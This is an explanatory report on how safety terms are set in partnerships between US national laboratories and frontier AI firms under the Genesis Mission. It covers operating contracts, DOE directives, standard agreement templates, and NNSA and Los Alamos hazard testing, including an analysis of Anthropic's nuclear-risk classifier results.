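# Who sets safety terms in partnerships between national laboratories and frontier AI firms

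## What do national laboratories and AI firms exchange, and who are the parties?

A national laboratory is a research institution that the United States government sponsors for long-term scientific work, usually involving equipment too large or too dangerous for a university. The Department of Energy has 17 of them. Their staff design and maintain nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and study subjects ranging from batteries to pathogens. Since 2024 the laboratories have also worked with firms that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The firms provide models, engineers and computing credits, while the laboratories provide data, instruments, supercomputers and experts, some of whom have knowledge they cannot legally share with the firms.

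A model that helps a chemist design an alloy might also help someone design a weapon, and software that operates laboratory instruments can make mistakes. Someone therefore has to decide what to test a model for, what laboratory staff may use it for, how much it may do unsupervised, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. It is hard to say who decides, partly because neither "the laboratory" nor "the government" is a single party.

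### The laboratories and the bodies above them

Federal employees run only one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. At the other 16, the department hires a university, company or consortium to run the government facility under a management-and-operating contract. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle, runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Triad National Security, which Battelle formed with the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, runs Los Alamos in New Mexico. The practice dates from the Second World War, when the Army wanted university scientists and industrial engineers to build the atomic bomb without making them civil servants. The department still uses contractors for much the same reason, since they can hire and pay people more freely than a federal agency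 can.

As a result, several parties have authority over how a laboratory scientist uses a chatbot. A physicist at Los Alamos who asks a chatbot a question is Triad's employee, sits in a government building, and works under federal requirements that Triad has turned into its own procedures. The firm that made the chatbot also has its own rules.

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in New Mexico are the nuclear weapons laboratories. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the Energy Department. Ten of the other laboratories come under the department's Office of Science. Federal staff in a site office (NNSA calls its own "field offices") oversee each laboratory's contractor on site. They assess the contractor's performance and approve the safety case for hazardous work. These staff are few compared with the thousands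 of contractor employees they oversee.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is outside this chain of command. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its staff test firms' models, but they don't run any of the 17 laboratories and cannot give them orders. Its resources are also limited. GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte questioned at a congressional hearing whether NIST's newly authorised AI centre had the funding to do its job. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, replied that NIST's AI evaluation work would benefit from more resources and that the government has trouble recruiting AI experts.

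The White House is involved mainly through the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science, which President Trump created by Executive Order 14363 in November 2025. The order puts the Energy Secretary in charge of using the laboratories to join researchers, computers and data in one system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Official accounts have since differed on who leads the programme. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), published in July, describes it as "led by the White House". The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), updated in November, says the department leads it in coordination with the science adviser. The programme's director is Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary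 for Science, so the difference may be a matter of emphasis. It would matter if the department and the White House disagreed about a condition on a firm's model.

CAISI has no prominent place in the programme. When NIST (2026) announced in August that it was joining, it assigned two of its efforts to the NIST centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure.

### What each side gives and gets

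The most obvious thing the firms offer is access to their models. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an event in which more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields. OpenAI has also installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three NNSA laboratories share.

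Anthropic has rolled out its model, Claude, at Livermore, a project it lists as past work. For the Genesis Mission, it "seeks to provide" the department's researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build AI agents for the department's priorities and software that connects Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic lists the engineers and agents among "potential future arrangements".

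In return, the firms get things they cannot easily buy. OpenAI lists close work with domain experts, access to scientific infrastructure, and evaluation in the places where scientists do research. Scientists at the 1,000-person event gave structured feedback to help develop future systems, and Anthropic plans to use what it learns to improve its tools. The firms presumably also have a commercial interest, though neither mentions it, because a laboratory that builds its methods around one firm's model is likely to become a long-term customer.

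Government data also attract AI firms. Under the White House's July plan, the Department of Veterans Affairs will combine its health records and genomic data with the Energy Department's supercomputers, and NASA will open more than 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes and spacecraft to AI analysis. NNSA will contribute decades of its own data and specialised test facilities to the search for new materials for the nuclear weapons complex. Agencies are contributing these resources to research projects, and the agreement for each project determines whether a participating firm may keep any of the data or train a commercial model on them.

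Much of the information about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, which the law treats as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The people who could judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a bomb mostly work inside the government's system and may not discuss the details with outsiders, so an AI firm cannot easily make that judgment on its own. This is why Anthropic worked with NNSA to develop its nuclear risk classifier, a program that identifies dangerous conversations. In biology, OpenAI and Los Alamos have developed evaluations of how scientists can safely use AI systems at the laboratory bench.

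Much of the computing power exchanged in these partnerships now flows from the firms to the laboratories, even though the laboratories own many supercomputers. Companies provide credits for use in commercial data centres and are helping to supply the laboratories' own new machines. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists one called Lux as a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, and two more, Equinox and Solstice, as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. Solstice follows a model that includes "industry investments and use cases", according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*. This suggests that companies that help to pay for the machine will also run their own work on it. NNSA keeps separate systems for classified work, and it expects the next one, Mission, to be running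 in late 2027, according to Nvidia.

A firm's model may run on a government machine, as one does on Venado, laboratory staff may send their work to a firm's cloud, or the two sides may share hardware. The location matters for safety because whoever controls the machine is usually best able to keep the logs and switch the model off.

### From the first agreements to $2.4 billion in pledges

The first arrangements, in 2024, were small and focused more on risks than on scientific discovery. NNSA began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risk, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced joint work on biology, and the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with both firms that gave it access to major new models before release.

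By the end of 2025 the emphasis had moved to scientific productivity. On 18 December the Energy Department announced memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with 24 organisations. An MOU records what two parties intend to do together, usually without enforceable duties. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with chipmakers, cloud companies and the prize foundation XPRIZE. Some already had projects at the laboratories, while others had only answered a request for expressions of interest. Radical AI, a New York company with no active project, went "back and forth" with the department to fit the text to its specialty, according to its chief executive in FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. The 24 documents are therefore not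 all identical, and a firm with something to offer could negotiate the wording. OpenAI's MOU sets up a framework for sharing information and leaves projects to later agreements.

The Genesis Mission Consortium followed in February 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), it gives members a single point of access to one another's resources, and its tasks include "executing agreements". The department administers the consortium through TechWerx, an intermediary run by the non-profit RTI International. The consortium's working groups deal with AI models and their validation, data standards, computing infrastructure, and robotics. None has "safety" in its title, although model validation could include it.

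According to the Department of Energy (2026), the consortium had all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies by July. However, membership lists do not reliably show who is involved. An undated list of partner organisations on the department's website includes Google, OpenAI and xAI but omits Anthropic without explanation, although Anthropic was among the largest contributors that autumn.

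Companies also take part in the research. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams applying for a share of the programme's $293 million in grants had to include a private partner, and that companies outnumbered both universities and laboratories among the participants in the first 278 projects. By October there were 297 projects.

The sums that companies promised grew quickly. In July the department announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. On 8 October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) lists the largest contributors as Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million, OpenAI with $200 million, and Anthropic and Google with $150 million each. The two chipmakers account for more than 60 per cent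 of the total, and the three developers of frontier models for about a fifth. The contributions will serve more than 15 federal agencies, so the laboratories will get only part of them.

These figures are pledges. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will divide the money among university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government. Nvidia has not stated the shares, so outsiders cannot tell how much will reach a laboratory. Credits are also hard to value because their worth depends on whether a researcher can find an available machine to use them on. Cloud capacity is scarce and expensive, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026) that it was unclear how the companies would reserve it for scientists.

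In November the Energy Department put the total at $2.5 billion and described it as "secured". It had used the same word in July for "committed partner support", so "secured" does not mean that the tools have arrived. The deliveries that can be confirmed are more modest and harder to price: the OpenAI models on Venado, Claude at Livermore, and Lux, which the department brought into operation within a year.

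The government is also contributing money. The White House's July announcement covered more than $5 billion in federal commitments across the agencies. That total combines research awards with funding opportunities and is not directly comparable to the companies' credits. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the programme.

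The department's July announcement lists contributions of computing, model access, expertise and direct funding, but no terms on testing or use. This is only weak evidence that the contributions come without conditions, since a press release would not usually include them. Still, a laboratory that accepts a firm's model as a contribution may have less leverage over its terms than one that pays for it.

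### Four kinds of safety term

In this report, a safety term is a provision that sets out what the parties must test, limit, monitor, report or stop to prevent harm, and who decides. Prices, patents and publication rights are not safety terms, even if the parties negotiate them in the same document. A safety term may appear in a contract, a statute, a firm's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with its models) or a laboratory's internal procedures.

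A deployment like the one on Venado raises four kinds of safety terms. Hazard evaluation terms cover whether to test, before the model goes onto the machine, if it could help a person build a weapon, and what result would be bad enough to keep it off. Permitted use terms cover whether a weapons designer may use the model for work that the firm forbids to its ordinary customers. If researchers connect the model to other software so that it can plan and run simulations as a research agent, autonomy limits determine which steps it may take without a person's approval. If the model leaks data or damages an experiment, disclosure terms determine whether the laboratory must tell the firm, whether the firm must tell the government, and whether the public finds out.

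The Genesis Mission already has some of the structure needed to set such terms. The department's March slides show a "Safety and Security" team among the groups that build shared AI models and tools. They also show a department-wide group of experts drafting a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The slides do not indicate whether either group can refuse a firm's model or only advise.

The table below lists the actors with the legal power or practical means to set each kind of term. Several may never have done so.

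| Kind of term | What it settles | Who could set it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard evaluation | Which dangers to test for, who runs the tests, and what result counts as a failure | The firm; NNSA and its laboratories; CAISI; the White House, by executive order; Congress |
| Permitted use | Who may use the model, and for which tasks | The firm, through its usage policy; the Energy Department and NNSA, through contracts and directives; the operating contractor, through rules for its staff |
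| Autonomy limits | Which actions a research agent may take without human approval | The operating contractor and the managers of each facility; the site office, where hazardous work needs its approval; the teams that build the Genesis Mission's platform; the firm, through controls in its product |
| Disclosure | Who must report test results, incidents and changes to a model, and to whom | Congress and state legislatures; the Energy Department, through contracts; CAISI, through its testing agreements; the firm, by its own choice |

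## Which documents carry safety terms, and who writes them?

The most important document is the operating contract between the Department of Energy (DOE) and the laboratory's contractor. An AI firm working with the laboratory may sign several documents with different parties, but it does not sign this one. The contract makes most of DOE's own rules for laboratory staff binding, including those on radiation protection and cybersecurity, and any agreement with an AI firm must be consistent with it.

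### How a department directive becomes binding

The department issues its internal rules as directives, mostly numbered orders. These bind federal employees directly, but they apply to a contractor's staff only through a standard clause in the operating contract, *Laws, Regulations, and DOE Directives* (2000), numbered 970.5204-2 in the department's acquisition regulation. The contractor must obey all applicable laws, even unlisted ones, but only the directives listed in an appendix called List B.

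The department's contracting officer, the federal official who can change the contract, may add, alter or delete requirements in List B without the contractor's consent. The officer must first give written notice, and the contractor then has 30 days to describe the effect on cost, schedule and technical work. The contractor can object or ask for more money, but the officer decides, and must announce the decision at least 30 days before the change takes effect. If the department wanted every contractor-run laboratory to test AI models before using them, it could write a directive and add it to the contracts within a few months, without any AI firm's agreement.

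The clause also lets the contractor analyse the hazards of a particular job and propose its own environmental, safety and health controls for it. Once the department approves them, they join List B and replace the general requirements. A laboratory could probably use this process for an AI system that operates dangerous equipment, although the clause predates such systems by two decades.

On 13 August 2026, the department announced a large revision of its directives. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the revision as a way to give scientists more time for research while keeping safety and security standards rigorous. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 revised or cancelled directives, 34 of which were in the lab's contract. The lab's managers expected to spend the following weeks and months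 updating local policies and training to match.

A cancelled directive stays in force at a laboratory until someone removes it from the contract, so two laboratories can work under different editions of the same rule. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, was quick to add the new orders on outside research agreements. Its list of directives, *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, lists the orders with the date 18 August, 13 days after the department approved the one on cooperative research. Either the contracting officer gave notice while the orders were still drafts, or the contractor did not insist on the full notice period.

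Directives usually reach an AI firm only through the laboratory's operating contractor. The contractor remains responsible whoever does the work, and it has to pass requirements down to subcontractors only as far as it needs to for its own compliance. If a firm hands over a copy of its model and laboratory staff run it on the laboratory's own computer, the contractor can meet most of the rules by itself. If laboratory data go to the firm's cloud, or the firm's engineers come on site, the contractor needs the firm's cooperation and has to write the relevant rules into their agreement. The department can also attach directives to contracts it signs directly with companies, through a separate clause, 952.204-78.

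These clause numbers may change, because the department is rewriting its acquisition regulation part by part. DOE's *PF 2026-57 Class Deviation to DEAR Part 915* (2026) revised the rules for negotiated contracts in June. Part 970, which covers operating contracts, could follow.

### The agreements that a firm can sign

The table sets out the usual position for each kind of document. Individual agreements can differ.

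| Document | Who drafts and approves it | Does it bind? | What the firm can negotiate | Usual safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | The department and the firm draft and sign it | Usually not | Much of the wording | Little; it leaves details to later agreements |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | The operating contractor drafts it from the department's standard text; the contracting officer approves it or delegates approval | Yes | The work, each side's contribution, and clauses that the department has not protected | Site safety, security, export controls and liability |
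| Strategic partnership project | The operating contractor drafts it from standard terms; the department approves it or delegates approval | Yes | The task, price and schedule, and some rights in the results | Site safety, security and liability |
| User-facility agreement | The department supplies the template; the operating contractor signs | Yes | Very little | Rules for the site or computer, and user training |
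| Purchase or licence | The operating contractor and the firm, often starting from the firm's terms; the department reviews some purchases | Yes | Most terms, depending on who needs the deal more | The firm's usage policy, and rules on data and security |
| Consortium membership agreement | TechWerx administers membership for the department | Unclear without the text | Unclear without the text | Unclear without the text |
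| Genesis funding agreement and the project agreements under it | The department supplies templates; it signs the first with the firm, and the operating contractor signs the others | Yes | Milestones, ownership options and project details | Site safety and, in some projects, testing before release |
| Operating contract | The department and the operating contractor | Yes, but only those two | Nothing, because the firm is not a party | Every directive on List B |

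The texts of the 24 MOUs from December 2025 do not appear to be public. Any promise in them to test a model or share the results is probably unenforceable, so their practical use is to set the subjects that the binding agreements will cover.

A CRADA is a contract for joint research. Both sides contribute staff, equipment or other resources. The firm may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the firm. DOE (2026) reissued its order on these agreements, now numbered O 483.1C, on 5 August. The operating contractor negotiates with the firm from a standard text in which certain clauses are double-underlined. The contractor can accept legally sound changes to the other clauses, or swap in alternatives the department has already approved, without sending the agreement back for a full review.

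The August order also lets the contractor approve some projects itself. The contracting officer can approve a "master scope of work", a general description of a type of project. The contractor then decides in writing whether each new project fits the description, and regularly reports the ones it has approved. It can approve classified work this way only with specific permission from a federal security official. The head of the local federal office must withdraw any signing authority delegated to the contractor if the contractor misuses it.

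This system is supposed to match oversight to risk, but the order's risk categories are statutory risk, financial risk, human or animal subjects, and national security. The order does not mention AI or treat a model's capabilities as a reason for closer review. A contractor could reasonably classify a project that uses a powerful commercial model for ordinary chemistry as low risk and approve it under a master scope of work. A federal official might then learn about the project only from the periodic report.

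The order imposes the same safety duties that apply at any research site. The contractor must ensure that projects comply with environmental, health and worker-safety rules, and must protect classified and sensitive information. The firm normally has to indemnify the government and the contractor, which means paying for general and product liability claims that arise from the agreement. This liability gives the firm a financial reason to take care but does not require it to test anything.

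In a strategic partnership project, an outside customer pays the laboratory for work. DOE's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (O 481.1F, 2026), which replaced a 2018 order, covers work for customers such as companies. DOE's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (O 481.2A, 2026) covers work for other federal agencies. The first would apply if an AI firm paid a laboratory to test a model for biological hazards, and the second if CAISI paid for the same test. In both cases, the customer helps write the statement of work and so has a say in which hazards the laboratory examines.

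User-facility agreements let outside researchers use equipment such as a supercomputer or an X-ray source, and a firm that signs one must follow the facility's rules. In ordinary purchases, by contrast, an AI firm will usually offer its standard commercial terms. The laboratory's operating contractor makes these purchases as a private company, through a purchasing system that the department oversees. Such purchases are the most common way for a firm's usage policy to become binding on a laboratory.

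The Genesis Mission relies less on purchases than most federal programmes do. An industry executive told ExecutiveGov that it depends more on companies contributing in the hope of future revenue than on contracts for services. Contributions still need terms; for example, someone at the laboratory has to accept the conditions for using a firm's computing credits.

The membership agreement for the Genesis Mission Consortium does not appear to be public either. RTI International, which manages the consortium's administrator, TechWerx, expects members to do joint work "under future project agreements", so membership probably does not settle how a laboratory may use a firm's model. The working groups could still matter, because any safety standard they wrote would become binding if the department put it in a directive or the parties put it in a contract.

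### What Executive Order 14363 asks for

The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) also requires the Department of Energy to standardise its partnerships. It gives the president's science adviser general leadership of the programme. Section 5(c) makes the Energy Secretary responsible for arrangements with outside partners, in coordination with the science adviser and the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto.

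The Secretary must develop standard frameworks for partnerships, along with agreements for using data and sharing models. The Secretary must also set policies on who owns, licenses and commercialises the results, including inventions from AI-directed experiments, and establish procedures for vetting users and collaborators. Outside collaborators who use the programme's data, models or computers must meet "uniform and stringent" requirements for data access, as well as cybersecurity standards.

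These provisions are mainly meant to protect the government's research from theft, leaks and foreign access. They do not require anyone to find out whether a partner's model could help someone make a weapon, or whether it behaves reliably enough to use in a laboratory. The order does not use the word "safety". The provision closest to a safety requirement, section 3(b), requires the programme's computing platform to meet standards for classification, supply-chain security and cybersecurity. An official might read supply-chain security to cover an AI model, but such a check would normally look for tampering or an untrustworthy supplier.

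The omission has a reasonable defence, since the order is about scientific productivity, and CAISI and NNSA already test models for hazards under other arrangements. However, the order also directs the department to bring AI into biotechnology and nuclear research, where the same tools can be both useful and dangerous. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, noted that the government had not finished revising its rules for high-risk biological research when the programme began, and saw the programme as a good opportunity to do so. They added that an executive order cannot create new legal authority or funding, so the department has to write its partnership terms under its existing powers.

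Firms' lawyers read the order's scope similarly. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* advised clients that later guidance would determine who could take part and what compliance would involve. It emphasised cybersecurity, classification and intellectual property, and did not mention testing the models themselves.

Section 5(c) has no deadline, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Several other parts of the order do have deadlines. For example, the Secretary had 90 days to list available computers and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform.

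The department has nevertheless published standard agreements, but only for one round of Genesis grants. It posted the first set, DOE's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* (2026), on 31 March and a revised set on 2 July. Together they cover partnerships, data use, model sharing and ownership. In March the department was still drafting general standards for cybersecurity and vetting, which do not appear to be public.

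The Secretary's first annual report on the programme was due by 24 November 2026. It goes to the President through the science adviser and the budget director. The order does not require publication, and no public version appears to exist. The report must cover the "scope and outcomes" of partnerships with companies, but the order does not require it to include hazard test results or accidents.

### What the standard Genesis agreements add

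The July documents, DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), are for the teams that won Genesis grants, and they go further on safety than the executive order. The department signs a funding agreement with the organisation leading a team under its "other transaction" authority, which lets it avoid many of the normal rules for grants and purchases. If a laboratory takes part, its operating contractor and the lead organisation also sign a Bridge Agreement, which is based on the same statute as a CRADA. Projects with confidential data also need a Data Use Agreement.

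Most of the safety language in the funding agreement concerns physical work at a laboratory. The firm must follow the site's rules, and if it does not, the laboratory may order it to stop some or all of its activities there. Wording about the model that the team will build appears in square brackets, which means that the negotiators can leave it out. Under this wording, a team may have to demonstrate that people can interpret and control the model, that it resists adversarial attacks, and that its design reduces the risk of misuse.

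The Data Use Agreement deals with AI more directly. The parties must write a plan for responsible AI that follows NIST's risk management framework. They must test for bias, robustness, security and privacy problems. Where appropriate, they must decide when a person has to approve an action in safety-critical work.

The template's most important hazard provision covers any model or dataset that "could enable harmful capabilities", with pathogen design, chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as examples. Before the parties release such a model or dataset or allow its use outside the project, they must carry out a safety assessment and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous results. The department added this kind of hazard evaluation to its template although the President did not request it in the order.

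Under the provision, the laboratory and the firm do the testing themselves, and no independent party has to confirm the result. They are supposed to follow the NIST standard "applicable for the project", but the template does not name one or specify a test result that would forbid release. The parties may restrict access to a high-risk model or not publish it, but if they release it, they must add safeguards that suit the risk. Laboratory staff can use the model within the project before it is tested or any safeguards are added. The clause is therefore much better suited to controlling what leaves a project than to checking a commercial model that a firm brings in.

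Open projects lack even this provision. The March set listed one Bridge Agreement, and the July set includes a second version for teams that intend to publish everything, including the model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves). This version has no Data Use Agreement and no red-team clause of its own. Each party can review the other's publications and object within 30 days, but the publishing party only has to consider the objection. The standard terms therefore require hazard testing for some models with controlled access, but not for models that anyone will be able to download. This gap probably matters little for the main products of firms such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not want to publish their weights. It matters more for a scientific model that a university and a laboratory build on an open one.

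A team can also negotiate the terms. The department sends out editable versions of the documents and describes its Bridge Agreement as the preferred form. When a laboratory leads a project, the conditions come through its operating contract instead. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) gained a clause for this purpose in July, H.46, which the laboratory must pass on to the other members of its team. For confidential projects, the clause requires the Bridge Agreement to cover at least permission to use data, protection of shared data, and ownership of the AI products. This minimum does not include red-team testing, so a firm could ask to remove the testing provision and still meet it, although federal officials could object when the department reviews the agreement for approval.

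These templates do not automatically cover a firm that only donates credits or gives laboratory staff access to a chatbot. That firm's terms depend on its licence or other agreement with the laboratory.

### An example: a firm's model on a laboratory computer

Suppose a firm leads a Genesis project to predict how metal alloys fail. It supplies a copy of its language model, which the laboratory installs on its own supercomputer, and the two teams then fine-tune the model with confidential data. The following documents apply:

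- the operating contract and the directives on its List B, which bind the contractor
- the contractor's own rules for the computer, such as who may have an account and which software may run
- the firm's funding agreement with the department
- the Bridge Agreement between the firm and the contractor, with its Data Use Agreement and statement of work
- the firm's licence for the model, including its usage policy if the parties have made that part of the deal

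The firm may also have an MOU with the department and belong to the consortium, but neither is likely to affect how the computer runs.

No clause ranks all of these documents. The funding agreement's order of precedence covers only its own parts, with the main articles first, followed by the milestones, reporting requirements, data rights and patent rights. The department's CRADA order has a broader rule for partners who bring federal money to a joint project. If the terms of their federal award conflict with the operating contract, the operating contract prevails unless the department approves a waiver. This rule probably applies here, since the Bridge Agreement uses the CRADA statute, but it does not cover a conflict with a firm's private licence.

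If the licence requires the laboratory to send every prompt and answer to the firm for misuse checks, but a directive on List B forbids sending this project's data to an outside company, the laboratory must follow the directive. The contractor has already promised the department that it will comply, and signing another agreement does not release it from that promise. Only the department can grant an exemption. The Data Use Agreement also supports this result, because anyone using laboratory computers must follow the laboratory's policies and security controls.

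But the directive does not force the firm to supply its model on those terms. The firm could agree to let laboratory staff keep the logs and look for misuse, or it could withdraw. Under the Data Use Agreement, the licence for technology that a party owned before the project is revocable. If the laboratory has already signed a licence it cannot honour, the contractor may also face a claim for breach of contract. The contractor's lawyers therefore need to find such conflicts before anyone installs the model.

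The result is different if the firm is stricter than the department. Suppose the firm's usage policy bans weapons work but no department directive does. Laboratory staff can comply with both by not using the model for weapons work, so the firm's ban holds as long as it is in the contract. A federal purchasing clause that requires firms to allow any lawful use could override the ban in contracts where the clause applies.

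Whether a firm's usage policy is part of the contract may depend on small drafting choices. The Bridge Agreement replaces earlier agreements on the same subject, which could include online terms that a laboratory employee accepted months before. The Data Use Agreement's list of prohibited uses refers only to law, regulation and national security requirements. However, one of the agreement's three options for owning a fine-tuned model expressly keeps the original model's licence conditions in force. A firm that wants its usage policy to apply to the fine-tuned model should choose that option or write the policy into the agreement.

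Fine-tuning could also leave the government with permanent rights to a model that it cannot run without the firm's permission, unless the parties settle this in advance. The template gives one side, either the firm or the department and its contractor, an irrevocable licence to deploy what the project produces, and the other side a more limited licence. But a fine-tuned model contains most of the original, and the laboratory needs a separate licence to keep using the firm's original technology after the project ends.

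The rules may also change during the project. If the department adds a new directive to List B, the contracting officer has to consult the operating contractor but not the firm. The contractor may then need to amend the Bridge Agreement, and any such amendment requires the firm's signature and the department's approval. The firm can revise the usage policy on its website at any time, but it cannot materially change the Bridge Agreement or the Data Use Agreement without the same two consents.

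If the firm and the contractor cannot agree, the Bridge Agreement encourages the firm to contact the laboratory's ombudsman. If the dispute remains unresolved, it goes to a mediator whom both sides accept. The mediator can help them reach a compromise but cannot rule on whether the model is safe. Either side may end the agreement with 30 days' notice. In an emergency, laboratory staff can switch the model off without waiting, because they control the computer.

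## Who designs the nuclear and biological hazard tests, and who judges the results?

The standard Genesis agreements require hazard testing for some models but leave the laboratory and the firm to decide what the test should be and who should judge the results. Two older partnerships, NNSA's with Anthropic and Los Alamos's with OpenAI, are the best public guide to how they might decide.

A hazard evaluation involves four decisions: which danger to look for, how to test for it, how to score the answers, and what to do about the score. Government experts have mostly helped write and score the tests, while the firms have kept the last decision.

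### Why a firm cannot mark a nuclear test alone

Many engineering details of nuclear weapons are Restricted Data, so a firm's own physicists may not recognise a dangerous answer. Government weapons designers cannot simply mark the answers for them, because confirming a guess can itself reveal a secret.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for its o1 reasoning model, shows how much a firm can test without secret information. A researcher at MIT wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions, 222 on nuclear engineering and 87 on harder subjects such as sabotage, enrichment and improvised devices. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team also found nine experts, who held 42 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The final ratings were low risk for 32 conversations and medium risk for 10. Four of the conversations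 were first rated high risk, but other experts lowered those ratings on review.

OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". The reviewers may well have been right about the four lowered ratings, but they could not consult classified material to settle a disagreement about weapon design.

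A firm needs less help with dangers from stolen or smuggled material. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) names a private company, Nemesys Insights, that tested whether Amazon's models would help non-state groups obtain or use illicit radiological and nuclear materials. Google used nuclear and radiological experts to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a comparison of firms' tests in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

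Biology has no legal equivalent of Restricted Data, and much of the relevant research is public. Several private contractors know the field well enough to write and grade a test. But they often lack a working laboratory where they can test whether a model's advice helps a person do lab work, while Los Alamos has several.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* revealed the project that November and reported that Anthropic believed it was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. In that environment, testers can type classified questions and discuss the answers freely, which they could not do on a firm's ordinary servers. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

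The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. NNSA was therefore still testing the model months after the public had started using it. NNSA's findings could improve later safeguards but could not have delayed that release.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity, although Axios reported that the company planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Outsiders do not know how many questions NNSA asked, how often Claude gave a dangerous answer, or whether the two sides had agreed in advance on what would count as a failure. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden had directed the Energy Department and other agencies to carry out AI safety tests in classified settings. That gave NNSA a mandate, but it still needed a firm willing to supply a model.

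### From red-teaming to a classifier

Red-teaming can reveal a model's capabilities, but it does not stop customers from misusing the model. After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic therefore began building their classifier for nuclear conversations, which Anthropic announced in August 2025.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA used its red-teaming to draw up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. This was a clever way around the marking problem, because Anthropic could learn which features of a conversation should cause concern without learning all the secret facts behind them.

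Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier. To protect users' data, they tested it with NNSA on artificial prompts instead of real conversations. They used NNSA's example prompts to generate hundreds of these, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and the two sides repeated the process.

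In the test that Anthropic reported, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, which is the source of the "96% accuracy" in the announcement.

The test set's rough makeup can also be calculated from these figures. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed, so its overall error rate of 3.8 per cent equals its 5.2 per cent miss rate multiplied by the harmful share of the set. That share was therefore about 73 per cent, or about 220 of the 300 prompts. The classifier missed about 11 of these, and the other 80 or so prompts were harmless.

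The accuracy figure means little by itself because it depends on this mix. On a set that was 99 per cent harmless, which would be closer to real traffic, the same classifier would score 99.95 per cent, but one that never flagged anything would still score 99 per cent.

A bigger weakness is that NNSA's list and examples shaped both the classifier and the test. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts for training as well as testing. If the same prompts served both purposes, the score probably overstates how well the classifier works. Even if they did not, the result mainly shows that the classifier applies NNSA's indicators consistently. It is weaker evidence that the indicators would catch a skilled person trying to disguise a question.

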